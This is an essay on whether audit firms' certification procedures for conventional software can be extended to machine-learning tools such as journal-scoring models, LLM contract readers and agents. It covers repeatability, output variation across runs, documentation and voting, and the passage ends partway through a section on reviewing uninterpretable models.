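# Can audit firms' quality controls for conventional software be extended to machine-learning tools?

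## How audit firms approve software tools and what approval assumes

In an audit, an independent accounting firm gathers evidence about a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present a true and fair view. In practice, a true and fair view means that the statements contain no material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to mislead someone who relies on them. A large company can record millions of transactions a year, far more than a team could check by hand, so auditors have for many years used software to total ledgers, recalculate balances and pick out entries that deserve a closer look.

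Large audit firms approve software tools before their staff rely on them. Specialists at the firm check the program's logic, test it on data with known answers, and repeat these checks when the program changes. This procedure, called certification, suits programs that follow written rules. Audit firms now also use machine-learning tools, for which nobody writes down the rules, and it is unsettled how much of the procedure can be applied to them.

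### Who answers for a tool

Responsibility for a tool is split between the firm and the engagement team, the auditors who work on one client. The international standard ISQM 1 requires the firm to run a system of quality management, meaning the policies and controls it uses to ensure that its audits meet professional standards. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, issues its own edition, *ISQM (UK) 1* (2021). This edition took effect on 15 December 2022, and the current text dates from September 2025.

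The engagement team is responsible for the evidence on its audit, and the partner who leads the team signs the opinion and must show that this evidence is sufficient and appropriate. *The use of Technology in the audit of financial statements* (FRC, 2020) makes clear that this duty extends to evidence from an algorithm. In practice, when a firm builds a tool into its standard audit method, with guidance on when to use it and what further work it requires, central specialists do most of the thinking about whether the tool complies with auditing standards, and the partner relies on them. This reliance makes mistakes in central approval more serious. One firm told the FRC that "if we get this wrong, we get it systemically wrong". A faulty tool repeats its mistake wherever teams use it, whereas an auditor's mistake damages one audit.

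Paragraph 32(f) of ISQM 1 requires the firm to set itself an objective: to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use appropriate technological resources. The word "appropriate" does most of the work there, and the standard's application material, a set of explanatory paragraphs, gives it some content. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) publishes a counterpart to ISQM 1, and the AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* lists what a firm may consider when it buys or builds an application:

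- whether the input data are complete and appropriate, and whether they stay confidential;
- whether the application operates as designed and achieves its purpose;
- whether its outputs suit the use that auditors will make of them;
- whether the general IT controls around it are appropriate, that is, the controls over who can access a system, who can change it and how it runs;
- what skills and training its users need, and whether the firm needs written procedures on how it operates.

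A firm may ban an application until it has approved it, or it may let an engagement team use an unapproved application if the team first works through the same list. The firm remains responsible for tools it buys from a supplier.

### Four example tools

The simplest of the four examples is a script that recalculates depreciation. Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset, such as a delivery van, over the years the company uses it. The script recalculates the client's charge for each asset from the cost, purchase date and useful life, and lists every asset where its figure differs from the client's. A person wrote each rule in a language such as Python or SQL, and another person can read it.

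The journal model scores accounting entries by how unusual they are. A journal entry moves an amount from one account in the ledger to another, and auditors examine journals closely because a manager can use a few of them to make the results look better. A conventional program would flag entries that match a list of warning signs, such as a round sum posted on a Sunday. Instead of writing such a list, the journal model's developers ran a training algorithm over a large body of past entries. The algorithm adjusted the model's parameters (a long series of numbers) until the scores reflected how rare each combination of account, amount, user and time was. The FRC found firms researching this use of machine learning in 2020 because it might find odd journals without their having to define "odd" beforehand. The developers freeze the parameters after training, so the same entry always gets the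 same score, but no line of code gives the reason for that score.

The contract reader extracts the prices, delivery dates, and rights to cancel or return that an auditor needs from a client's sales contracts to test revenue. It runs on a large language model, a system that uses patterns from very large training datasets to generate text in response to a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. The tool's designers control it largely through the prompt, which does not determine the output the way a line of code does.

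The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines agentic systems as ones that can orchestrate and carry out multiple tasks toward a goal with some degree of autonomy. Suppose an auditor asks an agent to test whether the client recorded its December sales in the right year. The agent selects the invoices, fetches the delivery notes, compares the dates, follows up the mismatches and drafts a conclusion. In most agentic systems, a language model acts as what the FRC calls the orchestrator, which interprets the goal and may also design the work program. If the task is the same each time, the system's designers can write the sequence of steps themselves and leave the orchestrator only to manage it.

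Real products mix these kinds of tool. The FRC points out that a system built around a language model may also contain calculators and validators that follow fixed rules, or a predictive component that detects anomalies. An agent could call the depreciation script as one of its steps. A certifier may therefore have to classify each component and then the combination.

### Certification at six firms

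In 2020 the FRC announced that it would look more closely at how firms approve tools before release. The resulting report, *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), covers BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The FRC published it on 24 June 2025 but based it on answers the firms gave in the second quarter of 2024. The FRC also held later meetings, read the firms' policies and templates, and observed the process for a small sample of tools. The report is good evidence of how these firms approved tools in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how well the approved tools work, since the FRC describes no testing of its own. The FRC presents the practices as observations and does not expect every firm to copy them.

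Generally, anyone in the audit practice who sees a need can propose a tool, and all six firms require a formal business case before they buy or develop software. Technical specialists and the methodology team, which writes the firm's instructions on how to audit, help define what the tool should do and where in an audit it belongs. Some firms leave the detailed data requirements until later.

Next the firm decides where to get the tool. The six firms prefer to take one from their global network. If the network has none, most prefer building to buying because they can control the design and fit the tool to their existing systems. All six have policies for in-house development that name technical roles and required approvals, and some test the product in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to see whether it meets the business case. When they buy a tool, all six consider the supplier's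 controls, data security and confidentiality, and may use questionnaires or third-party assurance reports to do so. One firm said it may run pilots with several vendors before choosing one. The FRC examined how the six firms identify and assess resources from their networks and suppliers in a separate review.

Every firm then tests whether the tool functions as intended and produces reliable output from its input. The FRC says this testing may include, for example, comparing the tool's output with an expected output and reviewing its logic or code, but it does not report how many firms do both. This is a gap in the evidence because the two methods catch different mistakes.

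The certifying team records its work in a template, which the tool's owner, the methodology team and the business typically sign off. The firms differ more in what they record. Most explicitly record the methodology team's input, and three of the six record an assessment of the supporting IT controls. Only two record the tool's limitations or the situations in which auditors should not use it. The other four told the FRC that they pass on such information, where relevant, through training and guidance. That may work for a widely used tool, but the FRC also found that firms typically reserve formal training for global tools that they expect to be used on many audits. At those four firms, a warning about a minor tool's limits depends on someone having put it in the guidance and on the auditor having read it.

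Firms often pilot a tool on selected audits before full release. Some choose lower-risk clients that are not public interest entities, a category that includes listed companies. After release, the firm adds the tool to a catalogue, which at most firms lists everything that has been certified centrally. Most firms then typically recertify the tool only when it changes.

Most firms apply the same certification process to every tool that goes through the centre, whatever its assessed risk or impact, so a ten-line recalculation and a trained model are assessed using much the same form. Most firms also take their process from the global network. Two firms put globally approved tools through a further UK certification and assign each tool a UK owner, while another UK firm does no additional testing of its own and relies on having taken part in the global work.

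### Tools made for a single audit

Everything so far concerns central certification, in which one team approves a tool for many audits. Auditors also write engagement-specific tools, each for a single client. These are mostly data analytics routines, written in SQL, R, Python or SAS or assembled in a package such as Alteryx. For example, a client with an unusual asset register might need its own version of the depreciation script. Some firms also treat a shared tool as engagement-specific if only a few teams use it.

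The audit team certifies these tools itself. Most firms give the team a template in which to describe the routine, the risk it addresses, the source of the data, the settings chosen (such as date ranges and search terms), and the steps taken to verify that the code works as expected. The completed template stays on the audit file, whereas the evidence for a centrally certified tool is held centrally. The FRC found this process less settled than central certification. In 2024 the remaining firms were still developing their process, some templates had wording that made them look optional, and at least one did not explain when to use it. Some firms also certify the underlying software, such as Alteryx, centrally and require the team to assess its own routine, while others rely on the team's assessment alone.

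Two firms have begun to standardise common routines that teams used to write for themselves, and to offer them to all teams. In group audits, a lead team relies on teams in other countries. If an overseas team has used a tool that is on neither the global nor the UK list of approved tools, firms generally expect the lead team to understand and review how the overseas firm certified it.

### What the firms said about AI

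When the firms answered, they were starting to deploy machine learning in tools that analyse whole populations of journals or revenue transactions. They were using generative AI, which includes language models, only for chatbots and similar productivity aids, and not yet to obtain audit evidence. The journal model therefore resembles tools in use in audits in 2024. The FRC had not then seen tools like the contract reader or the agent used to obtain audit evidence, but by 2026 it was publishing guidance on the risks of both kinds of tool.

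The firms told the FRC, when asked about AI, that it brought additional risks which their existing certification processes might not address, and they were planning to supplement or change those processes. The FRC urged them to do so as soon as possible because auditors were already using such tools. It said that certification may need to consider the underlying model's origin and version, the firm's reasons for choosing it, the data used for training, how far an auditor can understand and explain an output, possible bias, and extra guidance for users. The common headings that the FRC drew from the firms' templates seem dated by comparison. They include the testing of functionality and logic, data input requirements and supporting IT controls, but not training data.

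The firms have an interest in appearing competent, so their admission of a possible gap is more credible than a critic's complaint would be. But it is unclear from the FRC's account which steps would fail, and for which tools. Finding out requires examining what the steps assume.

### Why a few tests can be enough

To certify a tool, a central team runs it on a handful of inputs in one month. For the rest of the year, audit teams rely on it for inputs that nobody has tested. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which tends to have four properties. No standard lists them, but the procedure would make little sense without them.

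A tool is repeatable, or deterministic, if the same version always gives the same output for the same input. One test then shows what that version will always do with that input. A tool is inspectable if a competent person can read its logic and see why an input leads to an output. That person can then sort all the possible inputs into a few groups that the program handles in the same way, and one test can cover each group. A tool is stable if its behaviour stays as tested until someone makes a recorded change, so a test result still applies at the time of the audit if no change has been recorded. Finally, a test has a known answer if someone has established the correct output independently of the tool, which the tester needs in order to tell whether the tool's output is right.

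Take the depreciation script. Under the common straight-line method the charge for a year is

(cost − residual value) ÷ useful life in years × months in use ÷ 12

where the residual value is what the company expects to sell the asset for at the end. Suppose a machine costs £120,000, has a residual value of £20,000 and a life of ten years. A full year's charge is £10,000. The client's year ends on 31 December. The code asks four questions in order and stops at the first that applies. Had the company fully depreciated the machine before the year began? Did it buy the machine this year? Did it sell it this year? Does its useful life end this year? If none of these applies, the script charges twelve months, which makes five cases in all. An accountant works out the answer for each case on paper before anyone runs the script.

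| Test case | Months charged | Known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully depreciated before the year began | 0 | £0 |
| Bought on 1 October | 3 | £2,500 |
| Sold on 30 June | 6 | £5,000 |
| Useful life ends on 31 March | 3 | £2,500 |
| In use all year | 12 | £10,000 |

If the script reproduces all five figures, the firm has fairly strong grounds for using it on a register of 40,000 assets. The arithmetic within each case is the same for a van as for a crane, and the same version of the script will do in February exactly what it did in the test.

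That case rests more on reading the code than on the five tests. Five tests are enough only if someone has read the logic and confirmed that there are five cases to test. Suppose a tester who had never seen the code drew five assets at random from the register and found all five correct. A tool with an error rate of 45 per cent would still produce that result about one time in twenty, since 0.55 to the fifth power is about 0.05. To rule out an error rate above one per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the tester would need about 300 random assets without a single failure.

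The script must also handle a machine that the company buys on 1 April and sells on 30 September. The machine is in use for six months and should bear a charge of £5,000. But the code checks for a purchase first and, once it finds one, never checks for a sale, so it counts nine months to the end of December and produces £7,500. All five tests pass despite this error. A reviewer who reads the code line by line has a good chance of noticing the skipped check, while a tester who works only from expected outputs will find the fault only if they think to try that combination. It therefore matters whether a firm reviews a script's logic as well as comparing its outputs.

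Certification covers the script's arithmetic but, by design, not the useful lives it takes from the client's register. If the client has given ten years to a machine that will last six, the script's result will exactly match the client's incorrect depreciation charge. The audit team still has to judge whether ten years is reasonable.

### The same reasoning applied to clients' systems

Auditing standards contain a version of this argument, but they apply it to companies' automated controls rather than to auditors' own tools. A common control is the three-way match, in which the accounting system compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received. Auditors who want to rely on such a control have to test it, and the standards address how long they can rely on the result. These provisions are useful here because they show how regulators decide when one test of a program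 can support later reliance.

The fullest statement of what approval assumes comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Appendix B of its *AS 2201* allows a strategy called benchmarking, on the premise that "entirely automated application controls are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The auditor tests an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests if the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, the auditor continues to test them, and the auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline.

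The conditions are close to a definition of stability, and the rest of the appendix shows how much can undermine it. A control that calculates interest may depend on a table of rates, so a change in the table alters the result even if the program stays the same. Benchmarking suits a control better when the auditor can match it to a defined program, when the application changes little between periods, and when a reliable report shows the compilation dates of the programs in use. Even then, the baseline does not last forever. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file would hold only positive amounts. Once credits start to appear in the file, the control no longer works, although its code has not changed.

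Certifying software does not always depend on reading its code. According to the PCAOB's AS 2201, benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software when the vendor gives no access to the source code, because a change is then unlikely. The client's lack of access is an advantage here, since the argument is based on repeatability and stability. Auditors can do without reading the code because many automated controls have few cases to test. An invoice, for example, either matches or does not. Where there are more cases, the auditor has to find them. The Illinois CPA Society's Insight Magazine notes that a control may operate differently under different scenarios, each of which is an element of the control. It gives the example of a three-way match in which someone temporarily raises the tolerance from $50 to $50,000. A single test before or after that period would show the control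 working properly.

The international standard is more cautious than the PCAOB's. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2017) requires an auditor who wants to use evidence from an earlier audit to consider, among other things, whether the control is manual or automated, how effective the general IT controls are, and whether the lack of a change to the control poses a risk because circumstances have changed. The auditor must then establish whether the control has changed significantly, through inquiry combined with observation or inspection. The auditor must retest a control if a change affects the relevance of the earlier evidence, test unchanged controls at least once in every third audit, and test controls over significant risks in every year the auditor relies on them. These intervals apply to manual and automated controls alike, so the standard gives automation less weight than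 the PCAOB does.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 330 and ISQM 1, proposed revisions to ISA 330 and to the standards on audit evidence and analytical procedures on 5 August 2026. The consultation, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* (IAASB, 2026), runs until 15 December 2026. The board aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its March 2026 work plan update (IAASB, 2026).

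### Ordinary software falls short too

Conventional tools do not always meet the standard for approval, so it would be unfair to judge machine learning as if they did. The faulty depreciation script is wrong even though it is deterministic and readable. Much of the FRC review concerns weaknesses unrelated to AI. Some firms still use legacy tools that predate formal certification and have never been through it. The firms said they had tested these tools when they deployed them, though the surviving evidence may be less formal. An auditor may not be able to establish what the original testers tried or which version they tested.

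Bad input data are also a problem for conventional tools. A script that receives only 38,000 of a client's 40,000 assets will recalculate those correctly but miss the other 2,000. All six firms hold the engagement team responsible for checking that a tool's input data are complete and accurate, but some of the certification documents for central tools did not make this explicit.

Audit teams can also use a sound tool on an audit it does not suit. In its 2020 review, the FRC found a small number of audits in which teams had used data analytics on revenue even though the tool did not suit the client's circumstances. It attributed this to the firms' push for wider use. None of these findings led to a poor grade for the audit as a whole, but they show why it matters that only two firms wrote limitations into the certification record.

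ISQM 1 does not require the four properties either. Paragraph 32(f) requires appropriate resources, and the application material covers whether an application operates as designed and achieves its purpose. Neither passage requires identical outputs from identical inputs, or code that a person can read. A firm could in principle satisfy them with other evidence, such as a measured error rate together with a review of the output on each audit. The FRC suggested a similar approach in 2020 when it compared an algorithm to a member of the audit team, whose work someone else should review. Firms came to rely on repeatable output and readable logic to meet the requirement because the software of the time had both.

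The AUASB's *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025) takes this position explicitly, though it is guidance and lacks the authority of a standard. It applies the Australian paragraph 32(f) unchanged to AI audit tools, so the tools must be appropriate and firms must implement, maintain and use them appropriately. It also warns that the logic of such tools can change and that "code reviews and reperformance may not be possible". The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* recognises more generally that new technologies may make existing requirements harder to apply in practice. A firm that wants to certify the contract reader therefore has the same duty as it does for the depreciation script, but may have to meet it without code review and reperformance, the two methods it has relied on most.

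## When the same input gives different outputs

An auditor reperforms a procedure by running it again and comparing the two results. The comparison is useful only if the tool is repeatable. The depreciation script is repeatable, and the journal model, with its frozen parameters, normally is too. A firm can easily confirm this by scoring one client's ledger twice and comparing the files. Scores may differ in a late decimal place between machines, but that matters only for an entry almost exactly on the threshold for investigation. Apart from such entries, the existing control also works for the journal model.

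An auditor can upload the same contract to the contract reader twice, with the same prompt, and get two different accounts of the customer's right to cancel. Bukowski-Kruszyna (2025), head of audit data analytics at the accounting firm RSM UK, warns in *AI* that generative tools "produce unique results each time". That is too strong, since engineers can make a language model return identical text a thousand times in a row, but it is a sensible assumption about any tool whose set-up nobody has tested.

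### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Engineers call this random draw sampling.

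A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading token. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the contract reader is about to state a notice period and only two tokens are in contention, "30" with a score of 2 and "60" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "30" has a probability of 73 per cent. At 0.5 it has 88 per cent, and at 0.2 more than 99 per cent. The formula has no value at zero, so software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time. This is greedy decoding. It leaves nothing to chance, so one would expect the same prompt to produce the same text.

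### Why temperature zero is not enough

Greedy decoding repeats itself only if the scores do. Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the standard arithmetic of Python and most other languages:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Language models often use coarser number formats than this to save memory and time. One common 16-bit format, BF16, cannot distinguish 1.00012 from 1.

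*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the best explanation of why the order of addition can change when the prompt has not. A server processes requests from many users together, in a batch, because this is faster. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits its long sums into different blocks for different batch sizes, and so combines the partial totals in a different order. The scores for an auditor's prompt can therefore change with the number of other requests the server is handling.

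Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a different cause. They say the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, can execute the additions in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, but changing the batch size changed the result. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers can write software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size.

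A change in the last digits of a score matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent. Each token becomes part of the input for every later token, so a single different token can make the rest of the text very different.

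Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant software, which keeps the order of addition constant, all 1,000 responses were identical.

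Both birthplaces are correct, but differences between outputs can also affect accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied between set-ups with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in BF16, but did not vary at all in a 32-bit format. It was a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, so its outputs have many more chances to diverge. The two models that did not reason in this way varied by less than two points on the same problems.

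### How much outputs vary in practice

Atil and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy could differ by up to 15 per cent between runs at temperature zero. Later studies have examined tasks closer to an auditor's work.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models at IBM on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing client summaries, and turning questions into SQL database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times. At temperature zero, the two smallest models gave identical outputs on every task. Llama-3.3-70B was fully consistent on SQL but only 75 per cent consistent on the filings, and GPT-OSS-120B was 12.5 per cent consistent on all three.

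The evidence does not support the authors' conclusion that large models are inherently less repeatable and that regulated firms should use small ones. They tested five models from different developers on two services, so they cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of how each service runs its models. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS-120B after changing only the software that ran it. Two models, one of them IBM's own, had perfect scores, but 16 matching runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 81 per cent.

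The closest match to the contract reader is a test on medical device documents. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked models whether a manufacturer's documents met a stated requirement. Each response had to contain a label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine), a reason and verbatim quotations as evidence. He sent 70 such prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services, five times a day on two consecutive days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts did not get the same result in all five runs on the first day.

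| Model and service | Label differed | Cited passage differed | Any text differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

The last column matters least, because a reworded reason may mean the same thing. The label is the model's answer, and in ten of the fourteen combinations of model and service, it changed on at least one prompt. In one case, the requirement was for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level. Of five runs of Claude Opus 5.5, one answered "satisfied" based on one study in the file, one answered "not satisfied" based on a different study in the file, and three could not determine the answer. The cited passages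 changed more often than the labels did, which is awkward for an audit because a reviewer would look up those passages.

A test on a single day can also mislead. On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave every prompt the same label in all five runs, but one or two labels, depending on the service, differed between the days. Suzuki measured only consistency, so his figures do not show which models were right. He works for a company that sells a deterministic alternative, and the commercial services performed badly in his study. However, he used dated requests and public documents, which should make the measurements fairly easy for others to check.

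Average scores hide much of this variation. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ran three commercial models three times at a temperature of 0.7, and their average scores for question answering and reasoning moved by less than half a percentage point. But *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions, and the two runs disagreed on 94 records despite having similar overall accuracy. A certification report that gives only an accuracy rate would make those two runs look interchangeable, but an audit team that relies on the tool's reading of one large contract needs to know how consistently the tool reads that contract.

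Agents can also reach different final conclusions from the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each of 20 artificial data samples three times. The three stronger models each reached the same conclusion all three times on 70 to 85 per cent of the samples, and Qwen3-32B did so on 45 per cent.

### What the audit file has to contain

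Suppose a reviewer reruns the contract reader in March on a contract that the team processed in January, and the new output omits a cancellation right that the old one contained. The reviewer cannot tell from this whether the January output was wrong, the March output is wrong, or the team misreported what it saw. A mismatch from the depreciation script would point to a changed input, a changed program or a false record, but the contract reader's output may differ only because the server was busier.

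ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, does not require the reviewer's rerun to match. Its paragraph 8 asks for documentation from which an experienced auditor, with no previous connection to the audit, could understand what the team did, what results and evidence it obtained, and what significant judgements it made. For the script, a file containing the code and the input data goes a long way, because anyone can regenerate the output. For the contract reader the team has to save the output itself, along with enough detail to explain where it came from:

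- the exact contract file, and the text that the tool extracted from it if the contract was a scan;
- the full prompt as the model received it, including any passages that the tool looked up and inserted;
- the model version and the service through which the firm reached it;
- the settings, such as temperature and reasoning level, and on the firm's own servers also the GPU model and the configuration of the software that runs the model;
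- the complete output of every run, with its date and time.

There is evidence for even the items that may look excessive. In one of Suzuki's tests, the software that reads scanned pages produced different text for 13 of 42 documents, before any language model had judged them. The same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently on two services, so the model's name alone is not enough. Saving every run addresses a problem more familiar to auditors. A team that can rerun a tool and keep only one output can, deliberately or not, keep the one that causes the least work.

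These records can be kept in different places. In the contract-review example in the FRC's 2026 guidance, a tool selects higher-risk contracts for testing. The team documents on the audit file that it used the tool, why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, their risk indicators, and the testing that followed. The firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally. Central storage suits prompts and settings common to all audits, provided the audit file identifies the version. The example does not specify where to keep the model's raw responses, but the firm has to keep them somewhere a reviewer can access because it cannot rely on being able to recreate them.

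Researchers who use commercial models have reached a similar solution. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark of accounting reconciliations, notes that providers of these models offer no setting that guarantees repeatable output, so it releases the raw outputs and everything needed to reconstruct each prompt exactly.

Suzuki considers stored outputs second best because they cannot show that the approved system would still produce them. That is a fair objection when controlling changes to a tool, but paragraph 8 requires less. A reviewer who has the saved output and its quotation can check the extraction against the quoted clause in the contract. An exact rerun could not establish whether the extraction is right.

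### Settings and output rules

To make outputs more consistent, Khatchadourian and Franco recommend that financial firms fix the temperature at zero for all tools in production, but many current commercial models do not allow this. Eight of Suzuki's fourteen combinations rejected the setting, and the four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which compared repeated data analyses by language models, reports the same restriction for GPT-5-mini. Suzuki also tried reducing the amount of reasoning in the eight combinations that permitted it, but label changes became more frequent in seven of them.

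A firm that needs identical outputs can instead run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on its own servers with batch-invariant software. Suzuki did so with Google's Gemma 4 31B, sending requests from eight sources at once. With batch invariance switched on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. With it off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5. Batch invariance made the run 18 per cent slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with an unoptimised deterministic version, and 42 after the company improved one part of the software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, another program for running language models.

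The guarantee holds only while the equipment stays the same. When Suzuki moved his whole system to a different model of GPU, 34 of 776 labels changed. The firm also gives up its free choice of model, and it would be worse off replacing a model that varies occasionally with one that gives the same output every time but misreads more contracts.

Output rules are easier to adopt. The FRC recommends an "output schema", a set of fixed criteria that an output must meet, such as a required format, a plausible range or a cited source. If a tool that reads contracts must return the notice period as a whole number of days, its phrasing cannot vary, and the firm can compare two runs automatically. In Khatchadourian and Franco's tests, four of the five models produced identical SQL in all 16 runs even at a temperature of 0.2, but none was fully consistent on the filings at that setting.

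But requiring a fixed format does not make the content consistent. Suzuki required one wherever the service supported it, and the labels still changed. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* found that nearly all the set-ups it tested produced files with the right columns and plausible values, and it had to measure agreement between runs separately. A rule that checks the output against the source document does more, because it catches invented evidence. Suzuki's own system deletes any quotation that it cannot find in the cited passage and changes the label to "cannot determine" if no quotation is left. Across 776 assessments, this removed 41 quotations and changed 32 labels. The rule does not catch a genuine quotation from the wrong clause.

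Firms should also be careful with tolerances. Khatchadourian and Franco treat numbers within 5 per cent of each other as unchanged, which they say reflects materiality, the threshold above which a misstatement matters. But auditors set materiality for the financial statements as a whole. A tool that reads a contract price as £104 in one run and £100 in another has misread the contract at least once, and the same mistake could affect every sale under that contract.

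### Repeated runs and voting

If outputs vary at random, a firm can run the tool several times and take the majority answer. If a firm uses three independent runs, and each reads a clause correctly 90 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 24.3 per cent. The majority answer is right 97.2 per cent of the time, which cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

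The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and three runs of one model are not, because they share the same training, prompt and contract. Suppose that out of 100 contracts the model always misreads eight because their cancellation clauses use unusual wording, and makes an average of two random errors per run on the other 92. Each run is still 90 per cent accurate on average. Voting removes nearly all the random errors but none of the eight repeated ones, so accuracy rises only to about 91.9 per cent. Voting lowers accuracy on a clause that the model usually misreads. If a single run is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right only about 35 per cent of the time.

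In practice, repeated runs often make the same errors. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* had a verified list of 316 records that GPT-5.4 should have kept. The first run missed 55 of them and the second missed 54. Both runs missed the same 40 records, compared with about nine expected if the misses had been independent.

For some audit work, following up anything that any run finds seems a better rule than voting, because an auditor looking for cancellation rights usually worries more about missing one than about checking a false alarm. In the same figures, keeping every record that either run kept would have recovered 276 of the 316, compared with 261 for the first run alone, and would have raised the number of records to read from 493 to 548.

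The FRC suggests giving the same task to different models, which should share fewer errors because their biases differ. This also creates disagreements that a vote cannot settle authoritatively. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared models from seven developers on thirteen measures used in accounting and finance research, and found that the results depended on which model the researcher chose. It also cites Wang and Wang (2025), who found that averaging repeated runs of one model made its results more consistent. A firm could get both benefits by running each model several times and then comparing results across models, but someone would still need to read the contract when the models differ.

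Disagreement between runs is useful because it marks the contracts that need a person's attention. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that models should not be forced to be deterministic at all, because the spread of their outputs is valuable. This argument has some merit, since a contract reader running under greedy decoding on a fixed machine will report the same notice period, say 30 days, every time, with no sign that 60 days was almost as likely. Suzuki answers that a firm can keep its system deterministic and vary the configuration on purpose when it wants to gauge uncertainty. Either way, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A person who checked only the 94 records on which the two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed would have found 29 that belonged in the review, but not the 40 that both runs had missed.

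### Repeatable and wrong, variable and useful

The faulty depreciation script makes the same mistake on every run, and the journal model can give a fraudulent entry the same low score every time. As Khatchadourian and Franco put it, "Determinism controls randomness, not truthfulness". A contract reader that words its summary differently each time, but reliably finds the right price and cites the right clause, is more useful to an auditor than either of those tools. Audit firms already accept such variation in people's work, since two competent auditors will not write the same note about the same contract.

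The loss of repeatability weakens the argument for certifying a tool on a few tests. If the contract reader handles a particular clause correctly in nine runs out of ten, it will probably pass a single test on that clause and then fail on one audit in ten. Repeating the test five times helps only a little. As Suzuki points out, five identical outputs rule out only a chance of change above 45 per cent per run, by the same arithmetic as for the five assets drawn at random from the register. The certifier of a variable tool therefore has to estimate how often the tool's errors affect a price, a date or a right to cancel, and the firm has to decide whether the checks on each audit are enough for that error rate.

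## Reviewing the logic of a model that cannot be read

A reviewer who reads the depreciation script can find the mistake that all five tests missed. In simplified form, it lies in these two lines:

`if bought_this_year: months = purchase_to_year_end`

`elif sold_this_year: months = year_start_to_sale`

The word "elif" means "otherwise, if", so the script skips the second line for a machine that the company bought and sold in the same year. Reading the code also shows that the error affects all assets bought and sold in the same year, and no others. A failed test would have shown only that one machine's charge was wrong.

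Nobody can review the journal model this way. To score an entry, the software turns its details into numbers, multiplies them by parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the totals, and repeats the process with the next set of parameters. A reviewer could check the multiplication, but that would confirm only that the computer did the arithmetic correctly. The reviewer can also see in the file that parameter 4,017 is −0.0173, but has no correct value from accounting to compare it with, and the same parameter affects the scores of thousands of unrelated entries.

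Some trained models are readable. If training had produced just two numbers, say 0.2 for a large amount and 0.1 for a late posting, an auditor could debate whether they were sensible. Firms use bigger models in the hope of finding combinations of features that nobody would have thought to write down, and these models are hard to read because they can represent so many combinations.

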